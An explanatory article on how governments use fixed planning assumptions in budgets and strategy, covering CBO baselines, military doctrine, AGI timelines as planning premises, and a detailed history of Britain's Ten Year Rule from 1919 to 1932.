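# Fixed planning assumptions about major war and transformative AI in government budgets and strategy

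## What a planning assumption is and why budgets use them

In August 1919 the British Cabinet told its defence departments to revise their spending estimates for the coming year on the assumption that the British Empire would fight no great war for ten years. According to *Retrenchment and rearmament, 1919–1939* (Peden, 2009), this assumption, later called the Ten Year Rule, was meant to help the chancellor of the exchequer, Britain's finance minister, cut enough spending to balance his budget, and it guided defence policy in one form or another until 1932.

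The Cabinet's instruction was a planning assumption, a statement about the future that planners treat as true so that they can plan, whether or not they believe it. Governments make such assumptions about war, economic growth and, more recently, how soon artificial intelligence will match human workers. Officials can also make an assumption without writing it down, as they do when they leave war out of a ten-year budget and so assume peace.

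### Assumption and forecast

A forecast is an estimate of how likely something is, and it can be scored against what happens. Suppose a minister puts the chance of a major war within ten years at 15 per cent. One common scoring method squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the war happens, 0 if it does not), so lower scores are better. The minister would score 0.0225 if there were no major war in that time and 0.7225 if there were. The average score over many forecasts shows whether the minister has any skill.

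A minister who puts the chance of war at 15 per cent can consistently order every department to assume there will be none, because the order is a decision about what to pay for and depends on the stakes as well as the odds. Suppose, using invented figures, that full readiness would cost £100 billion over the decade and prevent £500 billion of damage if war came. At 15 per cent, the expected saving is £75 billion, which is less than the cost, so a minister who looks only at expected cost will tell departments to assume peace. If readiness would prevent £1,000 billion of damage, the expected saving at the same 15 per cent is £150 billion, and the minister should order them to prepare.

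Whether a war breaks out within the ten years therefore does not by itself show whether the order was wise. An assumption also contains less information than the forecast behind it. An official in a naval dockyard who is ordered to "assume no major war" does not receive the 15 per cent forecast, and cannot tell whether the minister thinks the premise is nearly certain or adopted it because the alternative cost too much.

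People confuse planning assumptions with scenarios, targets and worst cases. A scenario describes one possible future, such as a war that opens with a blockade in the fourth year. Staff usually test a plan against several scenarios, and the writers need not think any of them likely. A target is a result that someone intends to achieve, such as three more divisions by the sixth year. A worst case is the most damaging outcome that planners are willing to consider, such as two enemies attacking together without notice. Any of these can become a planning assumption, but only when someone with authority tells others to base their plans on it.

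### Why budgets need premises

Legislatures commonly approve spending a year at a time, but many governments also set departmental budgets for several years together, as the British Treasury does in its spending reviews. Weapons take much longer than either budget period to deliver. The *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, looked at 104 of the Department of Defense's costliest weapon programmes and found that the average time to deliver a capability had risen to over 12 years. GAO expects the average to keep rising because several programmes have postponed important milestones without changing their delivery dates.

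Lead time is the period between deciding to acquire a capability and having it ready for use. If a ship has a lead time of 12 years, its funding must be approved in a dozen annual votes and three or four multi-year settlements before it enters service. Whoever orders it in 2026 must assume something about what the navy will face in 2038 and for decades after that. If that assumption changes, the government cannot count on being able to speed up acquisition. The Department of Defense has a faster route for prototypes and early fielding, which programmes are meant to complete within five years. But GAO found that 18 of the 40 programmes that used it between 2018 and 2025 had started with immature technologies, and that some of the programmes it reviewed were ending without anything fit to field.

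A single assumption also helps a finance ministry compare departments' bids. If the navy budgets for a war in five years, the army for a war in fifteen and the health ministry for lasting peace, their bids differ partly because they expect different futures, and nobody can tell how much of the difference reflects merit. A shared assumption removes that source of disagreement, but if the assumption is wrong, every department is wrong in the same direction.

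Economic budgeting does this openly, through a baseline, which is the single path of growth, revenue and spending that officials use to calculate a budget. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), the nonpartisan agency that prepares estimates for the US Congress, publishes the best-known example. For its projections to 2036, CBO (2026) assumed that tax and spending laws would generally stay the same, and set cut-off dates for new information: 20 November 2025 for trade policy, 3 December for the economy, and 14 January 2026 for laws that affect the budget. Under these assumptions, the federal deficit grows from $1.9 trillion in 2026 to $3.1 trillion in 2036. The economic growth rate behind these figures is a true forecast, which can be checked later. CBO's *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (2026) puts it at an average of 1.8 per cent a year from 2027 to 2036.

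The premise that the law will not change is different, because nobody in Washington expects ten years without a new tax or spending act. The January 2025 baseline rested on the same premise, and later that year Congress passed a large budget law that added $4.7 trillion to CBO's projected deficits for 2026 to 2035, while higher tariffs reduced them by $3.0 trillion. The premise was wrong as a prediction within months, but it still served its purpose of giving lawmakers something to measure a bill against. CBO's *Frequently Asked Questions* defines a cost estimate as a comparison with what spending and revenue would be under current law, and warns that a policy option's estimated effect can change when the baseline does, even if the option stays the same.

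Congress sets targets later, in a budget resolution that gives overall totals for spending and revenue, sometimes for as many as ten years. It usually starts from CBO's baseline, but CBO does not estimate a resolution's effect on the deficit because a resolution contains aims and no specific legislation to cost.

CBO also has a rule for dropping an assumption that has failed. If an event that affects the baseline, such as a Supreme Court ruling, has happened or definitely will happen, the agency includes it in the next regular update and accounts for it immediately when analysing pending bills. Such a rule is harder to apply to an assumption about war, because a court ruling has a date, while people may disagree about whether a long peace has ended until fighting begins.

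### The military test for a valid assumption

Armed forces routinely plan operations with incomplete knowledge, and their doctrine contains an explicit test of when a planner may assume something. In the United States the test is in Joint Publication 5-0, *Joint Planning*, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publications Planning Series* describes as the keystone document for planning across the services. Small Wars Journal's *Facts and Assumptions at the Theater Strategic and Operational Levels of War*, a primer for planning staffs, quotes JP 5-0's definition of an assumption as something planners suppose about the present or the future and take as true "in the absence of facts". Under JP 5-0, planners may use an assumption only if it is logical, realistic and necessary for planning to continue. The primer distinguishes assumptions from facts, which are statements about the present.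 For example, planners can know as a fact that a country has signed an agreement to host American troops, but they can only assume that its government will still honour the agreement in the second month of a war.

The UK Ministry of Defence's *AJP-5* (2021) states that Britain adopts NATO doctrine where it can, so the British counterpart is NATO's manual. The current edition, *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Planning of Operations* (2026), took effect in June 2026 and says in almost the same words that an assumption has to be "logical, realistic and necessary for the planning to continue".

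The last condition is the easiest to overlook and probably the most useful. If the plan would be the same whether an assumption is true or false, planners should remove the assumption. NATO also bars planners from assuming away hard problems, so they may not ignore an adversary's capabilities or credit friendly forces with abilities or successes they are unlikely to have. Because any assumption may create a risk, staff must check each one against the risks they have already listed and add a new entry if none fits. At that point they record the risk's source, cause and consequences, but not its likelihood, because the odds and the damage depend on courses of action that nobody has yet worked out.

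NATO doctrine requires branch planning when an assumption proves false. A branch is a variation on the main plan for a particular turn of events. If the port of arrival is closed, for example, a commander can switch to another port without starting again. It helps if planners have already chosen signposts, which are observable events that would suggest an assumption is failing. NATO staffs do something similar when they list the information a commander most needs and tie it to the decisions it should trigger.

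The test is not binding on budgets. NATO addresses it to commanders and their staffs, and the Joint Chiefs treat even their own doctrine as official advice, which the commander's judgement can override. The ban on assuming a problem away also fits budgets awkwardly. A staff planning the defence of a coast may not assume that the enemy has no landing craft. A cabinet that assumes ten years without a great war assumes away the main thing its armed forces are for, but it may have sound reasons, since money spent on readiness cannot be spent on anything else.

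Branches are the larger difficulty. A commander who switches to a branch mostly redirects existing forces. A defence ministry that discovers in year six that its premise was wrong, and needs ships with a lead time of 12 years, has no branch to switch to unless it began paying for one long before. Whether it can respond in time depends on warning time, the period between the first recognisable signs of a threat and the moment when an adversary can carry it out. If warning time is shorter than lead time, ships ordered in response to a correct signpost will still arrive too late.

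### The forms an assumption can take

Planning assumptions about war and money come in five common forms, which differ in what they fix and in how they end.

| Form | What planners fix | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-term assumption | A period counted from one starting date, after which the premise runs out | No great war between August 1919 and August 1929 |
| Rolling assumption | A period that restarts every day or year, so that its end never gets closer | From 1928 the British government counted the ten years afresh each day |
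| Dated threat | A named year by which an adversary could or will attack | From 1934 the British Chiefs of Staff planned to be ready for war by 1939 (Peden) |
| Force-sizing assumption | The number, kind and length of the wars that a country's forces are built to fight | After the Cold War the United States sized its forces for two regional wars at nearly the same time |
| Economic baseline | One path of growth, revenue and spending | US output grows by an average of 1.8 per cent a year from 2027 to 2036 (CBO) |

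A rolling assumption lets planners put off ordering a weapon indefinitely, whereas a fixed-term assumption sets a deadline. If planners assume no war before year T, they can wait until year T − L to order a weapon with lead time L. Under a fixed ten-year assumption that starts in 1919, T is 1929, so planners have until 1923 to order a weapon that takes six years to build. Under a rolling ten-year assumption, T is always ten years away, so the deadline for ordering the same weapon is always four years away and never arrives.

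By contrast, if a ship takes 12 years to build, the last safe date to start it is always two years in the past. A ten-year assumption of peace therefore never gave planners a reason to delay that ship, unless they also assumed peace in years eleven and twelve.

A rolling assumption is correct if the yearly risk of war is constant, because the next ten years are then always as safe as the last ten were. But unlike a fixed-term assumption, which expires, a rolling one has no date on which anyone must check whether the risk is still constant.

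### AGI, transformative AI and AI timelines

Assumptions about artificial intelligence can take the same forms. "No human-level AI before 2035" is a fixed-term assumption. "Human-level AI is at least ten years away" is a rolling assumption if it is repeated every year. "A rival could have human-level AI by 2030" is a dated threat. All three are harder to check than the statements about war, because it is much less clear what would count as human-level AI. Most people would recognize a great war if one came, even though historians may disagree about the exact definition.

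The usual name for the event is artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025), in *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI*, define it as AI that matches or exceeds humans "at most economically useful cognitive work", and they acknowledge that other writers use the term inconsistently or reject it. Some prefer the term transformative AI, which means AI of any design whose effects on the economy or on power are comparable to those of the industrial revolution. Because AGI is defined by what a system can do and transformative AI by its effects, either could come without the other. A laboratory might build AGI and keep it off the market for years, or a set of narrower systems might together transform an economy.

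An AI timeline is an estimate or assumption about when AI will reach a stated level of capability. Without a stated level, the question "when will it arrive?" has no answer. Even the fairly careful definition that Negele and colleagues use leaves several things unspecified. "Most" work could mean most tasks, most jobs or most of the wage bill. A system might match humans only under supervision, or only at ten times the cost of hiring a person. And "arrive" could refer to the first laboratory demonstration, the day customers can buy the system, or the year when half the firms in a country depend on it.

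These choices can move a date by many years, because AI systems do not improve evenly. Negele and colleagues describe AI systems that reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, while a model from the same generation could not reliably run a small vending-machine business. A milestone defined as olympiad mathematics would have been met that year, but one defined as running a small business competently would not.

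Vague milestones have already reached budget speeches. In 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, told an EU budget conference that when the current budget was being negotiated "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050", and that the Commission now expected this the following year. Taken at face value, her remark means that a premise moved by about a quarter of a century within one seven-year budget. But neither date can be checked, because "approach human reasoning" specifies no task or pass mark. Negele and colleagues conclude that AGI is plausible and consequential enough in the near term for Europe to treat it as a "serious planning scenario", which is a more modest claim than a date for its arrival. In the terms used above, that makes it a scenario, because a government could fully accept the conclusion without telling any department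 to base its budget on it.

Which capability to specify depends on what the plan is for. A finance ministry mostly needs to know when firms will use AI widely enough to change output and tax receipts. CBO already assumes that productivity will grow faster as generative AI (the kind that produces text, images and code) spreads through the economy, and it can do so without assuming a date for AGI. A defence ministry may care far more about when a rival first has a working system in its laboratory, which could happen well before any effect shows in the growth figures.

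## The Ten Year Rule in Britain, 1919 to 1932

### The decision of August 1919

On 15 August 1919 the War Cabinet told the defence departments to assume that there would not be "any great war during the next ten years". Ministers added that "no Expeditionary Force is required for this purpose", so the army did not have to keep troops ready to fight on the European continent. Later summaries often leave out this second instruction, although it lasted longer than the first. The Cabinet dropped the ten-year assumption in 1932 but did not approve plans for a full expeditionary force until 1939.

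The government adopted the rule to save money. Three days after the decision, the prime minister, David Lloyd George, told the Commons that the government had to pay debt interest and pensions, and would gain little by cutting education. He saw "only one direction in which you can effect considerable reductions", which was armaments. According to Duncan Weldon in Engelsberg Ideas' *The fourth arm of defence*, the war had raised government debt from around 25 per cent of national income to about 135 per cent. Interest cost more than £300 million a year for most of the 1920s, compared with around £20 million in 1913. In the middle of the decade, interest payments were more than two and a half times what Britain spent on its army, navy and air force together.

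Lloyd George also recalled the Duke of Wellington's advice after the Napoleonic Wars and thought his own generation was unlikely to be eager for another war. This rough forecast was reasonable in 1919, but it gave no reason to choose ten years in particular, and the budget would have needed cuts whatever the odds of war.

Popular accounts usually credit the idea to Winston Churchill, then secretary of state for both war and air. Bell (2010), in *Winston Churchill and the Ten-Year Rule*, denies that Churchill instigated it. Silverman (1971), in *The Ten Year Rule*, treats it as an initiative of the War Cabinet, and Weldon says only that Churchill supported it. The evidence therefore favours a collective decision, made to solve the Treasury's problem, which Churchill backed even though he ran two of the departments that would lose money. Popular accounts probably infer his role in 1919 from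 his role in 1928, when, as chancellor of the exchequer, he started the process that changed the rule.

### The fixed term in use, 1919 to 1928

The Cabinet adopted the assumption in secret, but it was public by March 1922, when Hansard, the official record of Parliament, shows the war secretary confirming to the Commons that his department had received the instruction. The Committee on National Expenditure, which the government had set up to find savings, had already cited the assumption at the start of its report. The committee's cuts became known as the Geddes Axe, after its chairman. Under its terms of reference, the committee was to recommend "all possible reductions" in view of the state of the revenue. The Cabinet kept control of policy, though the committee could point out what the government would save by changing a policy.

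Each new government inherited the assumption without much discussion. In March 1923 a backbencher, Commander Bellairs, asked the prime minister whether it still applied to all three services, and Hansard (1923) records a one-sentence reply that it did. Britain's first Labour government took office the following January, and in February Bellairs asked Ramsay MacDonald whether he endorsed it too. Hansard (1924) records MacDonald's reply that his government had "not had occasion specifically to revise that instruction". He also described a part of the 1919 instruction that most accounts omit, which required the services to provide for expanding their trained units in an emergency. This was a small hedge against being wrong, a little like the branch that military planners attach to a doubtful assumption.

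The assumption did not settle arguments about particular weapons. Churchill became chancellor in 1924 and, as Weldon recounts, said in January 1925 that he expected a "long peace, such as follows in the wake of great wars". He wanted savings to cut income tax, and he warned the prime minister, Stanley Baldwin, that high defence spending could let the socialists win the next election. The First Sea Lord, the navy's professional head, complained that Churchill had gone "economically mad".

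In the summer of 1925 the Admiralty wanted three cruisers that year and four in 1926, according to a July press report in Papers Past, New Zealand's newspaper archive. Churchill and most of the Cabinet were unwilling to go beyond two in 1925 and three in 1926. The Cabinet settled on the Admiralty's total of seven over two years, which headed off resignations. Churchill, as chancellor, had failed to stop the two extra ships despite a ten-year assumption of peace, a matching forecast and the support of most of the Cabinet. The Treasury got a promise of savings elsewhere. The government told the Commons that the Admiralty would try to offset the cost by cutting maintenance and other charges, and that a committee of three would look for economies across the services (Hansard, 1925).

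### The text of July 1928

By the summer of 1928, only thirteen months of the original ten years remained. A large warship ordered then would probably join the fleet after August 1929, when the Cabinet's assumption of peace would no longer apply. The fixed term was therefore becoming less useful to the Treasury as an argument against new ships.

In June Churchill sent his colleagues a "Most Secret" memorandum on the navy's estimates. According to the British Cabinet's *The Basis of Navy Estimates* (1928), he proposed that the Committee of Imperial Defence, which brought ministers and service chiefs together to advise the Cabinet, should first recommend general assumptions to govern preparations for war. A sub-committee on the naval programme would then take up the detailed dispute between the Treasury and the Admiralty. The First Lord of the Admiralty, the minister for the navy, wanted the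 full committee to discuss those details before any sub-committee saw them. Churchill's order of business favoured him because any later argument about ships would start from a premise already agreed. The Cabinet asked the committee for its advice on the assumptions.

The committee met on 5 July and made three recommendations, which the British Cabinet's *The Basis of Service Estimates* (1928) reproduces in full. The first was that the services, when framing their estimates, should assume that "at any given date there will be no major war for ten years". The words "at any given date" made the assumption a rolling one. Churchill's memorandum had concerned preparations for war in general, but the recommendation covered only the estimates. It limited what the services could ask for, but did not forbid them to study or plan for an earlier war. *Interwar*, a history of the British and Commonwealth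 armies in this period, finds that Churchill meant to hold back mass production until the situation required it, without hampering new ideas, and that the army remained "free to experiment" with new weapons.

Under the second recommendation, the committee would review the assumption every year before the services drew up their estimates, and no later than June. Its secretary had to remind the prime minister of the review and take his instructions about putting it on the agenda. The review was therefore compulsory, but it depended on the prime minister's cooperation.

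Under the third recommendation, every British department had a duty to ask for an early review if changed circumstances made the assumption doubtful. The Foreign Office, for example, could not leave this to the Admiralty. The governments of the Dominions, the self-governing countries of the Empire such as Canada and Australia, had a right to ask for an early review too.

This version of the assumption stayed in force until someone persuaded the Cabinet to remove it, so popular accounts are fair to call it self-perpetuating. But the term is misleading about the safeguards, which were stricter than anything in the 1919 instruction. International School History's *The Ten Year Rule* wrongly says that the government had to renew the rule each year. Weldon comes closer when he writes that the assumption would stand until the Foreign Office or the Chiefs of Staff, the professional heads of the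 three services, thought differently. But they could only ask for a review, and any other department could ask too.

The arrangement was weak because the committee named no events, such as a neighbour's rearmament or the collapse of a treaty, that would oblige it to reconsider the assumption. It also did not say what would happen if a review ended in disagreement. Both omissions left the burden on whoever wanted to end the assumption. That person would have to show that a major war had become conceivable, while the Treasury could point to the cost of admitting it.

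The recommendations went to the Cabinet on 18 July. The British Cabinet's *Conclusions of a Meeting of the Cabinet* (1928) lists Baldwin in the chair and Churchill among those present. Later histories agree that the Cabinet adopted the rolling version in 1928. The Cabinet formally cancelled it four years later, which would be hard to explain if it had not been adopted.

Arthur Balfour, a former prime minister, objected in the Committee of Imperial Defence that nobody could declare war impossible for ten years "from any one moment", and that to be "nine and a half years away from preparedness" was a most dangerous idea. Some accounts date his protest to 1919, but it almost certainly belongs to July 1928. The War Cabinet made the 1919 decision, whereas Balfour was speaking to the committee that made the 1928 one, and his phrase "from any one moment" answers the later wording, "at any given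 date". His objection concerned the difference between the two versions. Britain would have been nine and a half years from its planned state of readiness only once under the fixed term, in early 1920, but could be about that far away every year under the rolling version.

### Reviews, doubts and cancellation

The 1928 timetable required reviews by June of 1929, 1930 and 1931, and the assumption survived all three. It is uncertain how closely ministers examined it in the first two years. They had other reasons to spend less, several of which appear in Hansard (1930). The navy's March 1930 estimates were more than £4 million below the previous year's, contained no new construction, and implied over 6,000 fewer personnel by the following year than in April 1928. Members of Parliament had tried to postpone the debate on them because the government was negotiating limits on naval armaments.

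In April 1931 the First Sea Lord, Sir Frederick Field, reported to the Committee of Imperial Defence that the navy's absolute strength had fallen so far that it could not efficiently protect British trade in a war. If the main fleet sailed east to defend the Empire, he said, too few ships would remain to protect the British Isles, and no port in the Empire was "adequately defended". As a service chief seeking money, Field had reason to stress the navy's weakness, yet even he blamed the ten-year decision only in part. He also cited the "clamant need for economy", which would have put pressure on naval spending with or without the rule.

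In 1931 MacDonald, prime minister again since 1929, wanted to abolish the assumption because he thought the international situation no longer justified it. His foreign secretary, Arthur Henderson, bitterly opposed him and won. The 1928 text was written as if the difficulty would be getting the question onto the agenda, but MacDonald, who alone controlled the agenda, raised the question and still could not end the assumption.

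The timing may help to explain Henderson's success. The government was preparing for the World Disarmament Conference, and according to a June 1931 debate in Hansard, all three parties sat on a sub-committee of the Committee of Imperial Defence to prepare for it. A foreign secretary would have found it awkward to explain why Britain had abandoned its official expectation of peace just before the conference, so an assumption adopted to save money now had a diplomatic use as well.

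Events in Asia then led to the end of the Ten Year Rule, which the reviews had left in place. On 18 September 1931 Japan's Kwantung Army began its seizure of Manchuria. *Far Eastern Crisis and the End of the Ten Year Rule* (Gordon, 1988) describes Britain at the time as recovering from a naval mutiny and about to leave the gold standard. Early in 1932 the fighting spread to Shanghai, where Britain had large interests. *Anxiety in Britain*, a February report in Papers Past, describes the service departments in London staying open all night, as they had during the Great War, and an emergency committee of ministers ready to meet at an hour's notice.

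The Chiefs of Staff now pressed hard to end the assumption, saying that all three services had developed great deficiencies under it. Gordon cites a paper to the Committee of Imperial Defence dated 23 February and the Cabinet's decision dated 23 March. The Commons debated Manchuria and Shanghai the day before that decision. The opposition leader, George Lansbury, remarked that the Disarmament Conference had opened with two of its members at war with each other (Hansard, 1932).

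On 23 March 1932 the Cabinet dropped the assumption, but warned that this "must not be taken to justify an expanding expenditure" without regard to the country's very serious financial and economic situation. The services had won the argument over the assumption but gained no money as a result. The Cabinet also adopted no new assumption to replace it, and did not name a likely enemy, a year by which Britain should be ready, or a size of force to aim for.

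### From the rule to rearmament

Twenty months passed before anyone began to fill that gap. In their annual review for 1933 the Chiefs of Staff again drew attention to serious deficiencies. According to the National Archives' *Extract from a review dated 1935 covering defence policy, 1923-1935* (1935), the Committee of Imperial Defence then recommended that the chiefs, its own secretary, and representatives of the Treasury and the Foreign Office draw up a programme to meet the worst deficiencies. This group became the Defence Requirements Committee, which first sat in November 1933 and reported in February 1934. Its job was to tell ministers what was missing so that they could decide what to fund. The list of members in the extract suggests that no ministers sat on the committee, although Weldon's account includes them.

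The committee identified Germany as the "ultimate" potential enemy. Its first priority for the air force was to complete an existing programme of 52 squadrons, which it thought would allow Britain, allied with France, to meet the German threat. British officials then knew of 234 German aircraft of military types and 65 more under construction. *Interwar* reports that, for the army, the committee recommended five mechanised divisions for the Continent, supported by fourteen divisions of the part-time Territorial Army.

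Neville Chamberlain, now chancellor, accepted that Britain needed an army that could stop Germany from taking the Low Countries. But he doubted that the Germans could be ready to fight within the five years the committee was considering, and he recommended spreading the army's programme over a longer period. The ten-year assumption had been dropped, but the service chiefs and the Treasury were still arguing about how many years of peace to assume, and the answer still determined how much the army could spend.

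Disarmament also continued to restrain the services after the rule ended. In February 1934, while the committee was still sitting, the air secretary asked for only two new home-defence squadrons and the rebuilding of two that existed on paper. He admitted he was "gravely perturbed" that other powers were building much faster. He held back because the disarmament talks were undecided, and because training people, buying land for aerodromes and constructing buildings would take years anyway.

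Spending increased in stages. Weldon dates the second stage to 1935, when intelligence about German rearmament persuaded the Treasury that it would have to borrow. The Cabinet approved formal rearmament in February 1936, almost four years after cancelling the rule. Service spending rose from £113.9 million in 1934–35 to £382.5 million in 1938–39, or from 2.8 to 7.7 per cent of national income. Weldon calls it the largest peacetime increase in defence spending in British history. The air force's budget grew more than sevenfold in those four years, while the army's tripled and the navy's more than doubled.

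The Treasury kept control of defence spending for most of that time. It rationed each service's money and scrutinised major purchases for their strategic value. Its officials saw economic strength as a "fourth arm of defence", which Britain would need in a long war and could exhaust by arming too fast. By the later 1930s they worried less about money than about skilled labour and factory space. The Treasury no longer had the ten-year assumption after 1932, but it could ration the services without it.

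The army waited longest. The Cabinet did not fully reverse the 1919 instruction that no expeditionary force was required until 22 February 1939, when it approved plans for a force of four infantry and two armoured divisions. The Defence Requirements Committee had asked for something similar five years earlier.

### What the spending figures show

To show the rule's effect, writers often compare defence spending in a year just after the First World War with a year in the early 1930s. One widely repeated series gives £766 million in 1919–20, £189 million in 1921–22 and £102 million in 1932. International School History gives £692 million for the first of those years and £115 million for the second.

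For 1921–22, a total of £189 million is much more plausible than £115 million. *Interwar* puts army spending alone at £95.1 million that year, so a total of £115 million would leave only about £20 million for the navy and air force, which cost £70 million three years later. The £115 million figure is close to the total for 1924–25 and may have been entered a few years too early. The £102 million for 1932 is the total for 1932–33, £102.99 million, with the decimals cut off.

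The £74 million gap between the two figures for 1919–20 is harder to reconcile. Britain was still paying to wind down the First World War, and the total depends on which of those costs a writer counts as defence. The gap hardly matters here, because that financial year began in April 1919, four months before the Cabinet adopted the rule, and neither figure represents a peacetime level from which the rule could have cut. Army spending fell from £974 million in 1918–19 to £45.4 million in 1922–23, mostly because the war had ended.

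From 1924 there is a consistent series for all three services in *Interwar*, which allows a closer look.

| Financial year | Air force | Army | Navy | Total (£ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1924–25 | 14.3 | 44.8 | 55.6 | 114.7 |
| 1927–28 | 15.2 | 44.2 | 58.1 | 117.4 |
| 1928–29 | 16.1 | 40.5 | 56.9 | 113.5 |
| 1929–30 | 16.8 | 40.5 | 55.8 | 113.0 |
| 1930–31 | 17.8 | 40.2 | 52.6 | 110.5 |
| 1932–33 | 17.1 | 35.9 | 50.0 | 103.0 |
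| 1933–34 | 16.8 | 37.6 | 53.5 | 107.9 |
| 1934–35 | 17.6 | 39.7 | 56.6 | 113.9 |
| 1936–37 | 50.1 | 54.8 | 81.1 | 186.1 |
| 1938–39 | 133.8 | 121.4 | 127.3 | 382.5 |

Totals vary a little with the method of counting. For 1937–38, *Interwar* gives £265.2 million in one place and £262.1 million in another. Its comparison of the great powers gives £397.4 million for 1938, while the table above has £382.5 million. These differences do not change the direction of the trend.

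Under the fixed term, defence spending was roughly flat, and slightly higher in 1927–28 than three years earlier. As a share of national income, it was not much lower in the mid-1920s than in the years before 1914. Spending was lowest in 1932–33, at 12 per cent below its 1927–28 level. National income was also falling, so the share fell only from 2.9 per cent in 1927–28 to 2.7 per cent in 1930–31, then rose to 2.8 per cent and stayed there until 1934–35.

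*Interwar* links the £3.65 million fall in the army's budget in 1928–29 to Churchill's success in making the assumption roll forward. The dates do not fit well, because that financial year began in April 1928 and the committee did not make its recommendation until July. The services could first have prepared estimates under the new text for 1929–30, when the total fell by about £0.5 million and the army's budget did not change. The larger cuts came in the following three years, with the Depression.

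The rule's cancellation provides a second test, because the other pressures remained in place. If the rule had been the main constraint on spending, spending should have risen quickly from 1933–34, the first full budget after the decision. It rose by £4.9 million that year and £6.0 million the next, returning to about its 1928–29 level. Fast growth began in 1935–36, in response to German rearmament.

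Both tests are limited because they only compare British spending between years. A planning assumption may have its main effect by stopping departments from asking for more money, so spending could have stayed flat because the rule blocked every new programme.

### The historians' dispute over harm

Until the 1980s most historians thought that Treasury power over the services rested on the rule throughout 1919 to 1932. M. M. Postan's official history of British war production takes this older view. Its first chapter, *Introductory*, argues that the size of the task of rearming in the 1930s depended on the services' low initial level of equipment as well as on the danger from Germany. It traces that low level to years in which the assumption of no major war governed the services' programmes. On this account, the rule deprived Britain of ships, specialist arms firms and research that it could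 not quickly replace. The strongest support for this view comes from the service chiefs, who said much the same in 1931 and 1932.

John Ferris challenged this view in the mid-1980s. In his account, the Treasury's power to cut service budgets was far from unlimited between 1919 and 1926, and the rule had little effect on service policy before 1924. Between 1924 and 1926 it began to work in the way historians had described. If he is right, the steepest cuts of the period came before the rule had much force.

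Ferris (1989), in *The Triumph of Treasury Control and the Ten-Year Rule, 1925–26*, is also kinder to Churchill than earlier writers. He argues that Churchill reduced the estimates far less between 1925 and 1929 than his predecessors had in the early 1920s, or than his successors did between 1929 and 1932. Churchill cut some of the programmes that the services proposed but left their existing strength alone. He also pressed the army to replace cavalry with mechanised units. The spending table is consistent with Ferris's argument, as the total fell by about 5 per cent between 1925–26 and 1928–29 and by about 9 per cent between 1929–30 and 1932–33.

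Bell agrees with the older historians that the Treasury used the rule to strengthen its control from 1925, and that Churchill strengthened the rule in 1928. But he thinks it did less damage, even in the 1920s, than historians have generally thought. He also does not hold Churchill responsible for the rule's effects after Churchill left the Treasury in 1929. The 1928 text supports him on this point, because it gave every later government a yearly chance to drop the assumption and gave every department a duty to raise any doubts about it.

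Peden discusses the rule within a broader account of Treasury control and divides the period at 1932. Before then, economic problems and the absence of pressing dangers reduced the armed forces; afterwards, the worsening international situation gave defence a rising priority. He still regards the rule as the guiding principle of policy in the first phase, a stronger claim than Ferris would accept for the years before 1924. He thinks many of the strategic problems of the later 1930s originated in the 1920s, but warns that it is easy to judge the 1920s unfairly by what came later.

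The historians disagree partly because they asked different questions. Postan asked why the services had so little equipment by the early 1930s, while Ferris and Bell asked how much of that shortage the rule caused. A government with heavy debts, no enemy in sight and voters who did not want another war would have cut defence even without a formal assumption. Judging the rule's effect therefore means comparing Britain with the rule to the same Britain without it, and the answer differs for ships, arms firms and research.

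There are strong explanations besides the rule for the fall in warship orders. The navy came out of the First World War with a large, young and expensive fleet, and its main enemy had disappeared. At the Washington Conference of 1921–22, the Americans proposed equality between the two navies and a ten-year holiday in building capital ships, and Britain accepted limits against the Admiralty's advice. Shipyards then received only a fraction of their earlier orders. The treaty and the rule were not wholly separate causes, though, because the British delegation had gone to Washington seeking as much relief from naval spending as it could safely get, which was also the purpose of the rule.

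A different belief among officials hurt the arms firms. *Whitehall, industrial mobilisation and the private manufacture of armaments*, a London School of Economics thesis, argues that officials had learned from the First World War that ordinary companies could mass-produce weapons once a war began. Specialist arms makers therefore seemed less important, and governments never made a policy to help them adjust to peace. The thesis gives this belief more weight than disarmament in explaining how Whitehall treated the industry. The belief was also an unnamed planning assumption, about supply rather than the date of war. An official who held it would have let the specialist firms shrink even if he expected war in five years.

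The case that the rule damaged military thinking is the weakest. The 1928 version restricted production but not experiment, and the army used that freedom. Between the wars, its General Staff issued four editions of its main doctrine manual, while the German and French armies produced two each. *Interwar* finds that by 1939 the British army in Europe was rather more motorised than the German one. However, it had only 146 armoured vehicles, while Germany had built 3,890 by September of that year.

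Those numbers are the best remaining evidence for the older school's view. When money came, industry could not carry out the whole programme because it lacked skilled workers and machine tools. Steadier orders in the 1920s might have kept more of both. Yet British and French factories together built 1,412 tanks in the first half of 1940, compared with 558 in Germany, so the lost capacity could be recovered, but Britain had needed more time to do it. In December 1938 the Cabinet Secretary was broadly content with the size of the effort, and regretted only that Britain had not begun it "a year earlier".

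A year earlier would have been 1934 or 1935, two or three years after the rule was cancelled. Of the delays between the first warnings and full rearmament, the rule most clearly accounts for the eleven months from Field's report to the cancellation. The Depression, the disarmament talks and Chamberlain's doubts about how soon Germany would be ready caused the next two delays: the twenty months before the Defence Requirements Committee first met, and the two years between its report and formal rearmament.

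The evidence still does not rule out a larger effect. Gibbs, in *Grand Strategy*, the official history of rearmament policy, cautions that Cabinet records show how the Treasury influenced ministers but reveal little of what happened inside the departments afterwards. A naval officer who expected a refusal might never have drafted a proposal, in which case the programme would appear in neither the spending tables nor the minutes of the Committee of Imperial Defence.

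## Assuming that a threat will be seen in time

A government that keeps small forces in peacetime usually believes that it can enlarge them before it needs them. British ministers in the 1920s believed this. According to the Lexington Institute, an American defence think tank, they were confident that they would be warned about a new enemy and would have the will to respond. This belief assumes that a major threat takes years to build, that other countries will notice it, and that they will then have time to prepare. It is a more careful assumption than "no great war for ten years", because it requires only that war not come before the country can get ready.

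### The warning-time condition

The premise holds only if the country can finish its response before the threat matures. Planners can count both periods from the moment an adversary starts to build the forces it would need. Let R be the time the country takes to recognise the threat, D the time its government takes to decide on a response and fund it, L the lead time of the weapons it orders, and M the time the threat takes to mature. The condition is then:

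R + D + L ≤ M

Suppose that analysts and ministers take three years to agree that a neighbour's build-up is dangerous, the government takes another two to choose and fund a response, and the new ships take eight more to deliver. The ships arrive after 13 years. If the threat matures in 10, the country must face it for three years without them.

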